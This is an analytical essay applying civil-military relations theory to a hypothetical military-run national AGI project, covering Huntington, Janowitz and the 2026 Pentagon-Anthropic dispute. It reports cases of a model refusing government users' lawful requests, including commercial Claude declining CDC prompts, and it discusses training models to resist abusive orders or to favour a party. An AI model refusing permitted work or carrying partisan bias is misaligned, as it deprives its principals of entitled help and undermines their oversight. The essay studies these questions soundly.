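# Civil-Military Relations Theory and a Military-Run National AGI Project

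## What a military-run national AGI project would be

Civil-military relations theory is the study of how a country's people, government and armed forces deal with one another. Much of it concerns the problem that a state needs an armed force strong enough to protect it, but such a force can also disobey or overthrow it. Since 2024, several American writers and one commission created by Congress have proposed a national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Most versions give the defense or intelligence services a large part in it. Such an effort would place a technology that its advocates compare to nuclear weapons in the hands of a small organization. The old question of how to keep an army obedient to the elected government would then apply to that organization.

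### The civil-military problem

The problem takes its usual name from *The Civil-military Problematique*, in which the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) asked how a military can be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and still obedient enough to do only what they authorize. This is difficult because soldiers who can force their will on an enemy can also force it on the society that armed them.

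Feaver was concerned about more than coups, which are only the extreme case. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) sets out his other concerns: a military can drain a society of its resources, drag it into wars it does not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests. Looking back almost thirty years later in *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) described the problem in nearly the same terms.

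Civilian control is the subordination of the armed forces to civilian political authority. The political scientist Lindsay Cohn, whom Blankshain quotes, finds broad agreement on three conditions for it. Civilians must have the institutions and authority to give orders, nobody may unduly influence them while they decide what to order, and the military must obey. In a country where nobody expects a coup, threats to civilian control tend to be less dramatic. The historian Richard Kohn writes that officers can frame the options so that only one looks sensible, predict disaster if civilians choose another, leak to the press, work through friends in Congress, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose. He notes that none of this need be illegal.

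Military effectiveness, meaning whether the force can protect the country, is separate from civilian control. Civilians can gain control by making the military less effective, for instance by keeping an army poor and small, but the tradeoff varies. Eliot Cohen, another scholar in Blankshain's survey, describes wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill who interfered in military decisions with good results, though he chose cases where the interference worked. Risa Brooks, who studied how states form strategy, expects strategic assessments to be best where civilians dominate and want similar things to the military, and worst where the two disagree and neither is clearly in charge.

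Democratic control concerns whether the civilians who give the orders answer to the public. A dictator may have complete civilian control of an army without any democratic control. Feaver holds that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge", and that right comes from the voters who delegated power to them. An AGI program that obeyed the president perfectly while Congress knew nothing about it would therefore be under civilian control, but democratic control of it would be weak.

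### Who has proposed a national project

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, billions of them in a large one. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. In practice, then, holding AGI means holding a set of files and the machines that run them.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the official proposal in November 2024, in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, and the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the best human minds at every task. The second standard is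 much more demanding and closer to what other writers call superintelligence.

The proposal is more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The commissioners asked for authority for the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the money to fund them. They also asked for the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX rating". This is the highest priority in the system that ranks defense orders, and suppliers must fill rated orders ahead of others. General Leslie Groves ran the original Manhattan Project for the Army, but the recommendation names neither a department to run the new program nor an officer to command it.

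Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the argument about command in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It goes roughly like this:

- Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will at first be the most powerful military weapon there is. A lead of months could decide a war.
- Democracies have settled that elected governments control the military.
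- If a private company builds superintelligence, its chief executive will hold military power that no democracy would knowingly give a private citizen. Such a person might even be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's help, because AI would by then do most of their work.
- Special governance arrangements at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", while constitutions, courts and the norm that generals refuse illegal orders have held for centuries.
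- The country therefore needs a "sane chain of command" for superintelligence, and only the government can supply one.

Aschenbrenner adds that no company can protect model weights against Chinese espionage without help from the intelligence agencies, and that the hardest safety decisions will come too fast for ordinary regulation to handle.

The second premise is sound, but it only supports control by an elected government, which a laboratory under a civilian department would satisfy as well as one under the Pentagon. The remark about automated staff also applies to government, because if an executive can act alone when AI does the work, so can a general, a defense secretary or a president. The norm that generals refuse illegal orders offers no protection when the plan needs no generals. Aschenbrenner concedes part of this. His chapter mainly forecasts that the government will take over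 whether or not anyone likes it, but he admits that the government might not be competent and that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies which department would be responsible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that a single department overseeing the effort would "probably have to be the Department of Energy". It cites the department's experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nonproliferation, and its ability to sustain larger programs than DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA, the NSA (the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency),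 US Cyber Command and the CIA would support it.

Most of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed also doubted that the government could run such a project from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of three things: security, control of the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command. Companies would build the system in a public-private partnership. Harris and Harris do not name the interviewees or give a tally of their views, so the conclusion is best taken as the informed judgment of two people. Their plan does show that people who take the Chinese threat very seriously can propose a detailed national project led by a civilian department.

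The same authors nonetheless insist that the project include offensive counterintelligence from the first day, because passive defenses would fail. A project formally under the Energy Department could therefore still involve many military and intelligence personnel.

### Four things "militarized" can mean

These proposals give the state quite different kinds of power, and the word "militarized" can cover any of them.

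| Relation | What the government holds | Who directs daily work | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Title to the laboratories, data centers and weights | Officials, or a contractor they hire | Outright nationalization, which Aschenbrenner thinks possible but unnecessary |
| Contracting | A right to the goods and services it pays for | The company | The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's multiyear contracts |
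| Supervision | A right to inspect, and perhaps to halt the work | The company | The Energy Department's role in Harris and Harris |
| Command | Authority to give binding orders, including on when to use the system and against whom | Officials or officers in the chain | Aschenbrenner's "sane chain of command" |

Harris and Harris use "project ownership" to mean the department in charge, which in their design mostly supervises. Aschenbrenner expects the government to contract out the work, as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and to command the result.

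That combination is familiar from bombers, where Boeing builds the aircraft and the Air Force decides where it flies. It works less well for AI, because Boeing no longer has a bomber after delivering it, while a company that delivers model weights delivers a copy and keeps the original unless someone makes the company give it up. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and that by this standard the proposed AGI project would be "unprecedentedly privatized".

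"The project" here means a hypothetical national effort to build and hold AGI under defense or intelligence command. It would still qualify if private engineers did most of the work, because command matters most for civil-military theory.

### What exists in December 2026

The United States has not announced a military-run national AGI project. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with events up to May 21, 2026, and found that the AI companies had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Nor had the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to set up such a project. Aschenbrenner expected the project by 2027 or 2028, so his forecast has not yet failed. Three government measures come closest to such a project.

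In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order of November 24, 2025, President Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the secretary of energy implements the mission, the president's science adviser leads it overall, and the order gives no defense official a place in the chain of command. The mission is meant to apply AI to science by training models on federal research data and building AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order does not set AGI as a goal. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

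The money and the work are also spread out. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) gives the cost as $5 billion and reports that two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports a total of 297 projects in the first year. For comparison, Harris and Harris cite an expected $300 billion in infrastructure spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025 alone.

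*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, gives a defense agency, the NSA, a role. The agency's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and the order disclaims any power to require a license, so this is at most a form of supervision that developers agree to.

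Ten days later the government showed that it could also compel a company to restrict its models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model, and considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear, because the two sides disagreed about how dangerous a flaw in the safeguards was and Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government eased the ban on June 26 and lifted it less than three weeks after imposing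 it.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in August that the June measures together amount to licensing that is voluntary "in name only". That seems a fair reading of the pressure on companies, though the measures still fall far short of command. Officials could switch a model off, but they did not take possession of the weights or tell anyone what to do with them, and the department that acted was civilian.

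An accord that the White House and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, points away from a military-run project. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the companies' voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and has told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term can mislead, since an Energy Department announcement about "super intelligence" for science concerns ordinary AI research.

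### Soldier, civilian, principal and agent

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent often knows more about the task and may want something slightly different. Feaver treated civilians as the principal and soldiers as the agent. Blankshain describes an American system in which the public delegates to the government, which in turn delegates to the military.

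The project would have a longer chain of delegation, running from voters to the president and Congress, then to a cabinet secretary, the project's director, and finally the officers, officials and company staff who handle the weights. Everyone in the middle is an agent of those above and a principal to those below. The president and Congress are also separate principals. The president directs the use of force, while Congress decides the military's size, equipment and organization. Deborah Avant compared the United States with Britain and found that divisions among civilians can make a military less responsive to them. A project director unhappy with the White House could look for allies in Congress, if someone there had clearance to hear the complaint.

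In this setting, whether someone counts as a "soldier" depends more on their position than on whether they wear a uniform. Civil-military relations theory is concerned with people who hold the means of coercion and understand them better than those who give the orders. An engineer with access to the weights fits that description, even as a civilian employed by a contractor, and may hold far more power than a colonel who manages the project's construction budget. Such an engineer also serves an employer with shareholders. Harris and Harris would let private investors keep earning returns from the project, so this second loyalty would be part of its design.

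"Civilian" is the easiest of the four words to misuse. In everyday speech it means anyone out of uniform, including the chief executive of an AI company or a physicist at Los Alamos. In the phrase "civilian control" it means legitimate political authority, which neither of them has. Putting a scientist in charge would therefore not by itself place the project under civilian control. A political appointee would have that authority, but only as far as the president delegated it. Harris and Harris warn that an appointee with a four-year term who happened to oversee a superintelligence project might end up with more power than any leader in history. That danger would exist even if every soldier in the chain of command obeyed orders.

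## Huntington: professional autonomy in return for political neutrality

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the best-known answer to the civil-military problem in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that civilians should let officers run military affairs, and that officers should in return stay out of politics and obey whoever lawfully governs. American officers still learn this idea early in their careers. Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the US Army War College, who wrote that soldiers have lived with Huntington's logic "since their time as junior lieutenants".

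In an AGI project, the same deal would let the technical staff decide how to build and test the model, and in return they would leave decisions about its use to the elected government. This arrangement is attractive when political leaders know far less about AI than the people building it. But Huntington's argument depends on what military officers are like, and AI developers differ from them in relevant ways.

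### The argument

Huntington began with two pressures on any military: the "functional imperative" to meet threats to the country, and the "societal imperative" that comes from the country's dominant ideas and institutions. *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* (Atkinson, 2023) recounts that the United States had long eased the conflict between them by keeping its army small except in a crisis. The Cold War made the threat permanent, so Huntington looked for a way to control a large army without weakening it.

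He found it in the idea of a profession, which for him has three marks:

- **Expertise.** Officers specialize in the "management of violence", meaning the planning and direction of an armed force. Firing a rifle well does not make someone a professional in this sense.
- **Responsibility.** The officer's client is society, which cannot do without security and has to trust the officer to use the skill for its benefit.
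- **Corporateness.** Officers belong to a body that sets its own entry standards and enforces its own ethic.

The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A country under serious threat needs people with military expertise that civilians lack.
2. Modern officers have that expertise and form a profession.
3. Military questions can be separated from political ones. Civilians decide policy and grand strategy, and officers decide operations and tactics.
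4. If civilians leave officers alone in military matters, officers will devote themselves to their work and keep out of politics.
5. Officers like these will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state".
6. So professional autonomy makes the military more obedient and more effective at the same time.

Huntington called this arrangement objective control, which he said works by "militarizing the military, making them the tool of the state". Under subjective control, one civilian group, party or class binds the military to itself. China's party-run army is the largest current example. Huntington thought armies under subjective control would lose battles because their officers would defer to civilians on military questions. Subjective control also leaves open which civilians should be in charge, and an army loyal to one party may not obey the next government.

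A president could try to exert subjective control over the project by filling the laboratory with loyalists or by having engineers train the model to favor the president's party. Training the model this way would take far fewer people than politicizing an officer corps, and every copy of the model would have the same bias.

The fourth premise is the surprising one, since one might expect a powerful organization to become more dangerous when left alone. Huntington's main American evidence was the period after the Civil War, when he believed that an isolated and neglected army developed high professional standards. Classics of Strategy's *Book: The Soldier and the State* describes how John Gates checked this history against the Army's personnel reports for 1867–97. Gates found that between 17 and 44 percent of officers serving in established commands were in the settled East, and that many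 of the others lived in cities such as Chicago and San Francisco. His findings undermine the claim about isolation more than the claim about autonomy, because an officer can live in a city and still have professional autonomy. But they don't support the idea that a closed AGI laboratory would become politically neutral because it was remote.

### Are AGI developers a profession?

| Test | Military officers | AGI developers |
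| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded expertise | Planning and directing organized violence | Building systems meant to do nearly all cognitive work |
| Client | The state | Employers, investors, customers and, in the project, the government |
| Licensing body | The state, which grants and withdraws commissions | None; each employer decides who is qualified |
| Shared code | An oath, military law and a service ethic | Voluntary codes and separate company policies |

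AGI developers have expertise, but it has no obvious boundary. If the government left them every subject in which AGI was competent, it would leave them almost everything. It would be more sensible to leave them only what they know, which is how to train a model, measure its errors and predict where it will fail. They can tell a general how often a model misidentifies a target, but that does not qualify them to judge whether a strike is wise.

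It is less clear who AI researchers' client is. A researcher can change companies and take much of the relevant knowledge along, whereas an officer cannot take a brigade to a better-paying employer. The government could become the researchers' only client by hiring the project's staff, but not under Harris and Harris's plan, which keeps private investors.

Developers fall furthest short on corporateness. The business ethics text *Professions* lists nearly the same marks of a profession as Huntington, including a high degree of organization and self-regulation. An AI developer whom one company dismisses for recklessness can start at another the next week, while a disbarred lawyer cannot practice at another firm. The Association for Computing Machinery publishes a code of ethics, but developers don't have to join the association to train a model.

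The most detailed codes in the AI industry are written for its models. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" that the company wrote. Writing and applying such a document does not give the staff a professional code of their own.

Congress could create a license, an oath and a training school for AGI developers fairly quickly, but a habit of neutrality would take much longer to form. Professional status also wouldn't necessarily make developers serve the public. Brooks points out that Huntington relied on the optimistic sociology of the 1950s. By the 1970s, researchers had also noticed that professions protect their members' income and status and compete for control of work. A licensed AI profession might use its authority over "safety" for the same ends.

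### Who decides what the model refuses?

The line between technical and political choices is hardest to draw in training. Suppose the project has a model that can design viruses, and a biodefense laboratory needs it for vaccine work. A team must decide when the model should refuse. The team writes sample requests, labels each with the response it wants, trains the model on them, and tests it on new requests.

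In an invented example, the tests leave two versions. The strict version refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, but also 80 of 1,000 legitimate ones. The lenient version refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and only 10 of the legitimate ones. The team can measure these rates, but which version is better also depends on how many users might be planning an attack, how bad an attack would be and how much harm a delay to vaccine research would do. Intelligence analysts can help estimate the number of attackers, but how much risk to accept is a political question.

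Huntington's division of labor suggests that the team should report the error rates and give its advice, the secretary should choose, and the team should deliver the chosen version even if it thinks the choice is foolish. As Blankshain explains, Huntington expected an officer to carry out a decision even when it "runs violently counter to his military judgment".

The procedure is a good start, but before the secretary sees anything, the team has already decided which requests to label dangerous and picked these two versions out of perhaps dozens. A team that wants the strict version could leave out a good compromise.

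Training also teaches general dispositions, which the model applies to requests nobody anticipated. The D.C. Circuit quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describing Claude's training as including "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom". How much weight a military model should give to political freedom is a political question, and engineers answer part of it whenever they write a training example.

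Huntington could reply that armies have always had this difficulty. Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire, mix tactics with politics, so civilians review them. Civilians could likewise write the project's refusal policy, ask for the full test results and have a separate team label the requests. This should work fairly well in cases that somebody foresaw. In other cases, the country would depend on the judgment of the people who made the training data, who do not yet belong to a profession that could vouch for it.

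Abusive orders raise a more serious problem. Huntington left officers some room to refuse a plainly illegal order, but Atkinson objects that he gave them no professional duty to resist civilians who abuse their power. That omission matters more if AI does most of the work, because an abusive leader would then have little need for officers who might refuse. A model trained in Huntington's ethic of obedience would carry out a leader's abusive orders as long as they were lawful. Training it to resist abuse would require someone to decide what counts as abuse, most likely the engineers who train it.

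### Critics and Huntington's replies

The British political scientist Samuel Finer attacked the link between professionalism and neutrality in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). Germany and Japan had highly trained officers who nevertheless intervened in politics. Finer thought professionalism could even encourage intervention. Officers may see themselves as servants of the nation and conclude that the current government is betraying it. As the only experts on defense, they may insist on deciding the size and equipment of the forces. They may also refuse to act against their own citizens. In Finer's view, a separate belief that civilians ought to rule keeps officers from intervening.

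Huntington had already argued that Japan's officers never acquired a professional outlook, and that Germany's lost theirs when Hindenburg and Ludendorff came to dominate the government during the First World War. This reply risks being circular, because if staying out of politics is part of the definition of a professional, no professional army can ever intervene. Brooks makes the same criticism of Huntington's measure of professionalism. A better defense would be that autonomy makes intervention less likely, which can be tested against history, and that officers also need to learn Finer's principle of civilian supremacy.

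Finer's point applies strongly to AGI developers. Some believe they are preventing human extinction or winning a decisive race against China. That gives them a reason to overrule a government that seems to be making a fatal mistake, and greater technical skill does not remove that reason.

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen objects to the line Huntington draws between the civilian and military spheres. The successful war leaders he describes held an "unequal dialogue" with their generals, in which both sides argued bluntly and repeatedly but the civilian had the final say on anything, including tactics. The reason, according to Classics of Strategy, is that the enemy reacts, so the relation between a war's goals and its methods changes as the war goes on. A leader who sets the goals and then withdraws cannot adjust them.

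In Huntington's defense, Cohen chose only successful cases. Huntington also gave civilians authority over policy and grand strategy, so he never proposed leaving a war entirely to generals. By 1963 he had gone further, writing in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* that Cold War deterrence required both "new methods of civilian control" and a new role for the military in making national policy.

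Cohen still seems closer to the truth for AGI. Training can produce abilities that nobody planned, so civilian officials will have to reconsider what they want as the work proceeds. But dialogue with experts helps only if they can follow the answers. Lincoln taught himself strategy from library books, and a president may find frontier AI harder to learn that way.

Risa Brooks objects that officers who learn that operations belong to them come to treat civilian questions as an intrusion. In *The Real Threat to Civilian Control of the Military*, she argues that this resentment makes it harder for civilians to check whether military activity serves their goals. Her example in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* is the 2009 review of Afghanistan strategy, during which military leaders pressed President Obama for more troops while seeming to underplay the political obstacles to success. General Stanley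 McChrystal, who commanded the international force, later said that as a "technician" he needed the troops to meet his operational objectives.

Brooks, in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, defines civilian control as a continuing process of oversight, so a military can obey every order and still be poorly controlled if nobody examines what it does when it isn't carrying out orders. She cites Anit Mukherjee's study of India, where civil servants firmly control the military but have too little exchange with it. This separation has damaged procurement, promotions and defense planning.

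Brooks also reports surveys in which many officers do not accept Huntington's norms. In the late 1990s, 28 percent of elite veterans thought it appropriate for an officer to leave the service in protest over an "unwise" order. By 2013 the figure in a similar survey was 63 percent, and 23 percent thought an officer should resist carrying out such an order even at the risk of a court-martial. These numbers are weaker evidence against Huntington than her argument about oversight, because he wanted officers to obey unwise orders and could blame the results on poor teaching. Brooks answers that his norms never explain what counts as political. Officers may sincerely think that resigning in protest is apolitical, although a public resignation can make a president's policy too politically damaging to pursue.

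AGI researchers could make the same mistake. If a third of the project's safety staff resigned over a deployment, they might see their resignations as a technical judgment, but the president would face a political crisis. And if the staff had as much autonomy as Huntington recommended, civilians might learn of the disagreement only from the resignations.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

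In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who sets the limits on a military AI model. Anthropic was a vendor, not part of a national AGI project, but the dispute concerned the same division of authority. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) provides the background.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could pick and strike targets by itself. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept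 these two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said that other vendors would never hold a "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

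Amodei refused. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts the law can reach | Defense Department | Potentially the whole federal government |
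| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company due process. She also found that the designation broke the procurement statute. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery, but it backed away from that claim when the evidence showed that the company had no such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

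The restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract covered an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The D.C. Circuit majority thought this was enough to find a supply chain risk. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and so had not punished its speech.

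The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes and actions, but the judges read similar facts very differently. In one well-documented case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. Congress defined a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product. Safety training that a company openly describes fits that definition poorly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

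Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Huntington's bargain can support the Pentagon's position. Under it, elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, and experts carry out those decisions. Thayer (2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*) argues along these lines that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic also failed the test of neutrality, because Amodei campaigned publicly for limits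 on military AI during the negotiations, which Huntington would not have tolerated from a general.

Huntington's theory can also support Anthropic. The company trained Claude, so it is well placed to answer the technical question of whether Claude can reliably choose targets. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and did not second-guess the Pentagon about operations. On this reading, Hegseth broke the civilian side of the bargain by punishing experts for professional advice. The argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic mostly argued that the law was inadequate, which is a political judgment even if it is correct.

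Both readings treat Anthropic as something like an officer corps, which it is not. Officers accept limits on their speech when they take a commission, whereas a company keeps its First Amendment rights when it signs a contract. Anthropic could also withdraw. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose one. The threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have taken away the company's right to withdraw. Developers inside the project might have no such right in practice, since the government could keep using the weights after they resigned.

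## Janowitz: keeping the staff tied to civilian society

In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz argued that a military that lost touch with the society around it would become dangerous, however professional it was. He therefore wanted officers to share civilian values and keep mixing with civilians throughout their careers. This was nearly the opposite of Huntington's advice that civilians should leave officers alone within their profession.

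In an AGI project, this would mean paying attention to who the researchers are, whom they talk to and where they go after they leave, though secrecy makes all of that harder.

### What Janowitz argued

Janowitz argued that when two countries can destroy each other with nuclear weapons, they gain little from fighting, so the main job of their armed forces becomes deterrence. Officers who advise on deterrence have to estimate what the enemy's leaders intend and how they will react to a threat, which are partly political judgments. Janowitz concluded that officers could not stay out of policy as Huntington wished, though he too opposed their taking part in partisan activity.

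Janowitz's *Sociology and the Military Establishment* (1959), a by-product of his research for the book, listed six trends that were "civilianizing" the armed forces. For example, new weapons needed more technicians with civilian skills, and politicians needed officers' advice on what new technology meant for strategy. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Chore or Challenge* (1964) similarly describes the rise of a "military manager" who uses the cost studies and economic analyses of civilian business.

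Janowitz did not expect the military and civilian worlds to merge. Armed forces still have to be ready for combat, and for that reason, he wrote, "the military rejects the civilian engineer as its professional model". Officers still admired the commander most. An AGI project would lack this limit, because engineers would be its most admired members from the start. The project might also reverse the change Janowitz observed, in which soldiers became more like civilians, by turning the civilians it starts with into a closed group.

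Like Huntington, Janowitz relied on professional standards to keep officers obedient, and Feaver pointed out that this makes the two theories more alike than their followers admit. But Janowitz added two conditions. Officers accept civilian control partly because they see that civilians understand and appreciate their work, and they belong to civilian society because they share its values. He also worried that the military might mistake its technical background for political expertise, and AI researchers pose an obvious risk of the same mistake.

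### The constabulary force

Janowitz called the military he wanted a "constabulary force". The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Janowitz Citizen* quotes his definition of it as a force that is "continuously prepared to act, committed to the minimum use of force", and seeks workable international relations instead of victory. The Centre's *Military Profession, Professional Mastery and Military Thinking* explains that he meant a force that is always available and no longer treats peace and war as separate conditions, although the word suggests policing. Janowitz later admitted that the book had "vaguely expressed" the idea.

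A constabulary AGI project would keep its model ready, use it sparingly and aim for a stable relationship with China. If the model found a way to disable a Chinese competitor's data centers, staff who think in terms of victory would want to use the method before China closed the gap. Those with a constabulary outlook would ask whether Beijing might take the attack as the start of a war, and would probably advise holding back.

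Janowitz's idea works best when neither side can win, as in a nuclear standoff. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead in superintelligence could decide a war, restraint could be far riskier than it was in the Cold War. Researchers who shared the public's fear of losing might then be no more restrained than generals.

### Schiff: agreement instead of shared values

The political scientist Rebecca Schiff objected in 1995 that the older theories generalized too much from American experience. Schiff proposed concordance theory, which has three partners: the military, the political leaders and the citizens. It predicts that the military is less likely to intervene in domestic politics if all three agree on four things:

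- the social composition of the officer corps
- the political process that decides matters such as the military's budget and size
- the way the military recruits
- the military's style, meaning its appearance, its rituals and the beliefs that guide it

Under Schiff's theory, the partners can agree either to keep soldiers apart from civilians, as Huntington's objective control requires, or to mix them, as Janowitz preferred. The theory also allows an officer corps drawn from a narrow class if the citizens accept it. It is therefore less demanding than Janowitz's theory, but it is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much agreement is enough.

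In an AGI project, the political leaders and the staff could agree fairly easily because the leaders would choose the staff, but citizens cannot agree to arrangements they have never heard of. Congress could publish the rules on who may work there, how long they may stay and who sets the budget, while keeping the research secret. Citizens could then accept or reject those rules, but would still not know what the staff were doing with the model.

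### What a secure site does to the mechanism

Janowitz's way of controlling the project would work roughly like this:

1. The project recruits people from many parts of society, and they bring widely held values with them.
2. They stay in contact with outsiders, so their values don't drift.
3. When an order or a technical choice leaves room for judgment, they choose roughly as the public would want.
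4. Outsiders see enough of the results to object when the staff get it wrong.

The third step matters more here than in an army, because the researchers' judgment shapes every copy of the model.

Suppose 400 researchers work at a fenced site. Investigators vet them before they start, security officers monitor their communications, and anyone who leaves has to wait before joining another AI company.

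Vetting narrows recruitment because investigators who look for foreign contacts and divided loyalties would turn away immigrants and people with relatives abroad more often than others. The AI industry employs many such people, and the export order against Anthropic in June 2026 covered some of the company's own staff. Recruitment can also narrow without vetting. Risa Brooks reports that nearly 80 percent of Americans who join the military have a relative who served, which makes other citizens less likely to know anyone in uniform. A project that asked its staff to recommend trustworthy friends could become similarly isolated from other citizens.

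New recruitment rules can change an organization quickly, though. *Exploring the Nexus of Military and Society at a 50-Year Milestone* reports that far more women and minorities joined the US Army almost as soon as the draft ended in 1973. Under conscription, the Army had limited women to 2 percent of the force.

Secrecy would disrupt rotation back to civilian life the most. Janowitz admired the citizen-soldier, who serves for a while and then goes home, but a researcher who goes home still knows the project's secrets. Janowitz also described the continual rotation of officers between posts inside the military. A closed project could still do this. A researcher could spend a year in the security office and learn how colleagues elsewhere in the project think, but this would not help connect the staff to civilian society.

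Outside education is the tie to civilian society that would survive best in the project. Janowitz noted that the military spread an officer's education over a whole career, while civilian professionals got theirs in a single period. The project could likewise send each researcher to a university every few years to study law or history. They could listen freely in seminars but could not describe their own work, so nobody there could challenge it.

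Researchers could also follow public debate, but the public could not debate a program it knew nothing about. Risa Brooks argues that armed forces are unlikely to fix serious internal problems, such as sexual assault or abusive leaders, without outside pressure. Politicians may not apply that pressure unless voters care. Staff who know that security officers read their messages may also avoid political meetings and controversial friends, which could weaken their ties to civilian society.

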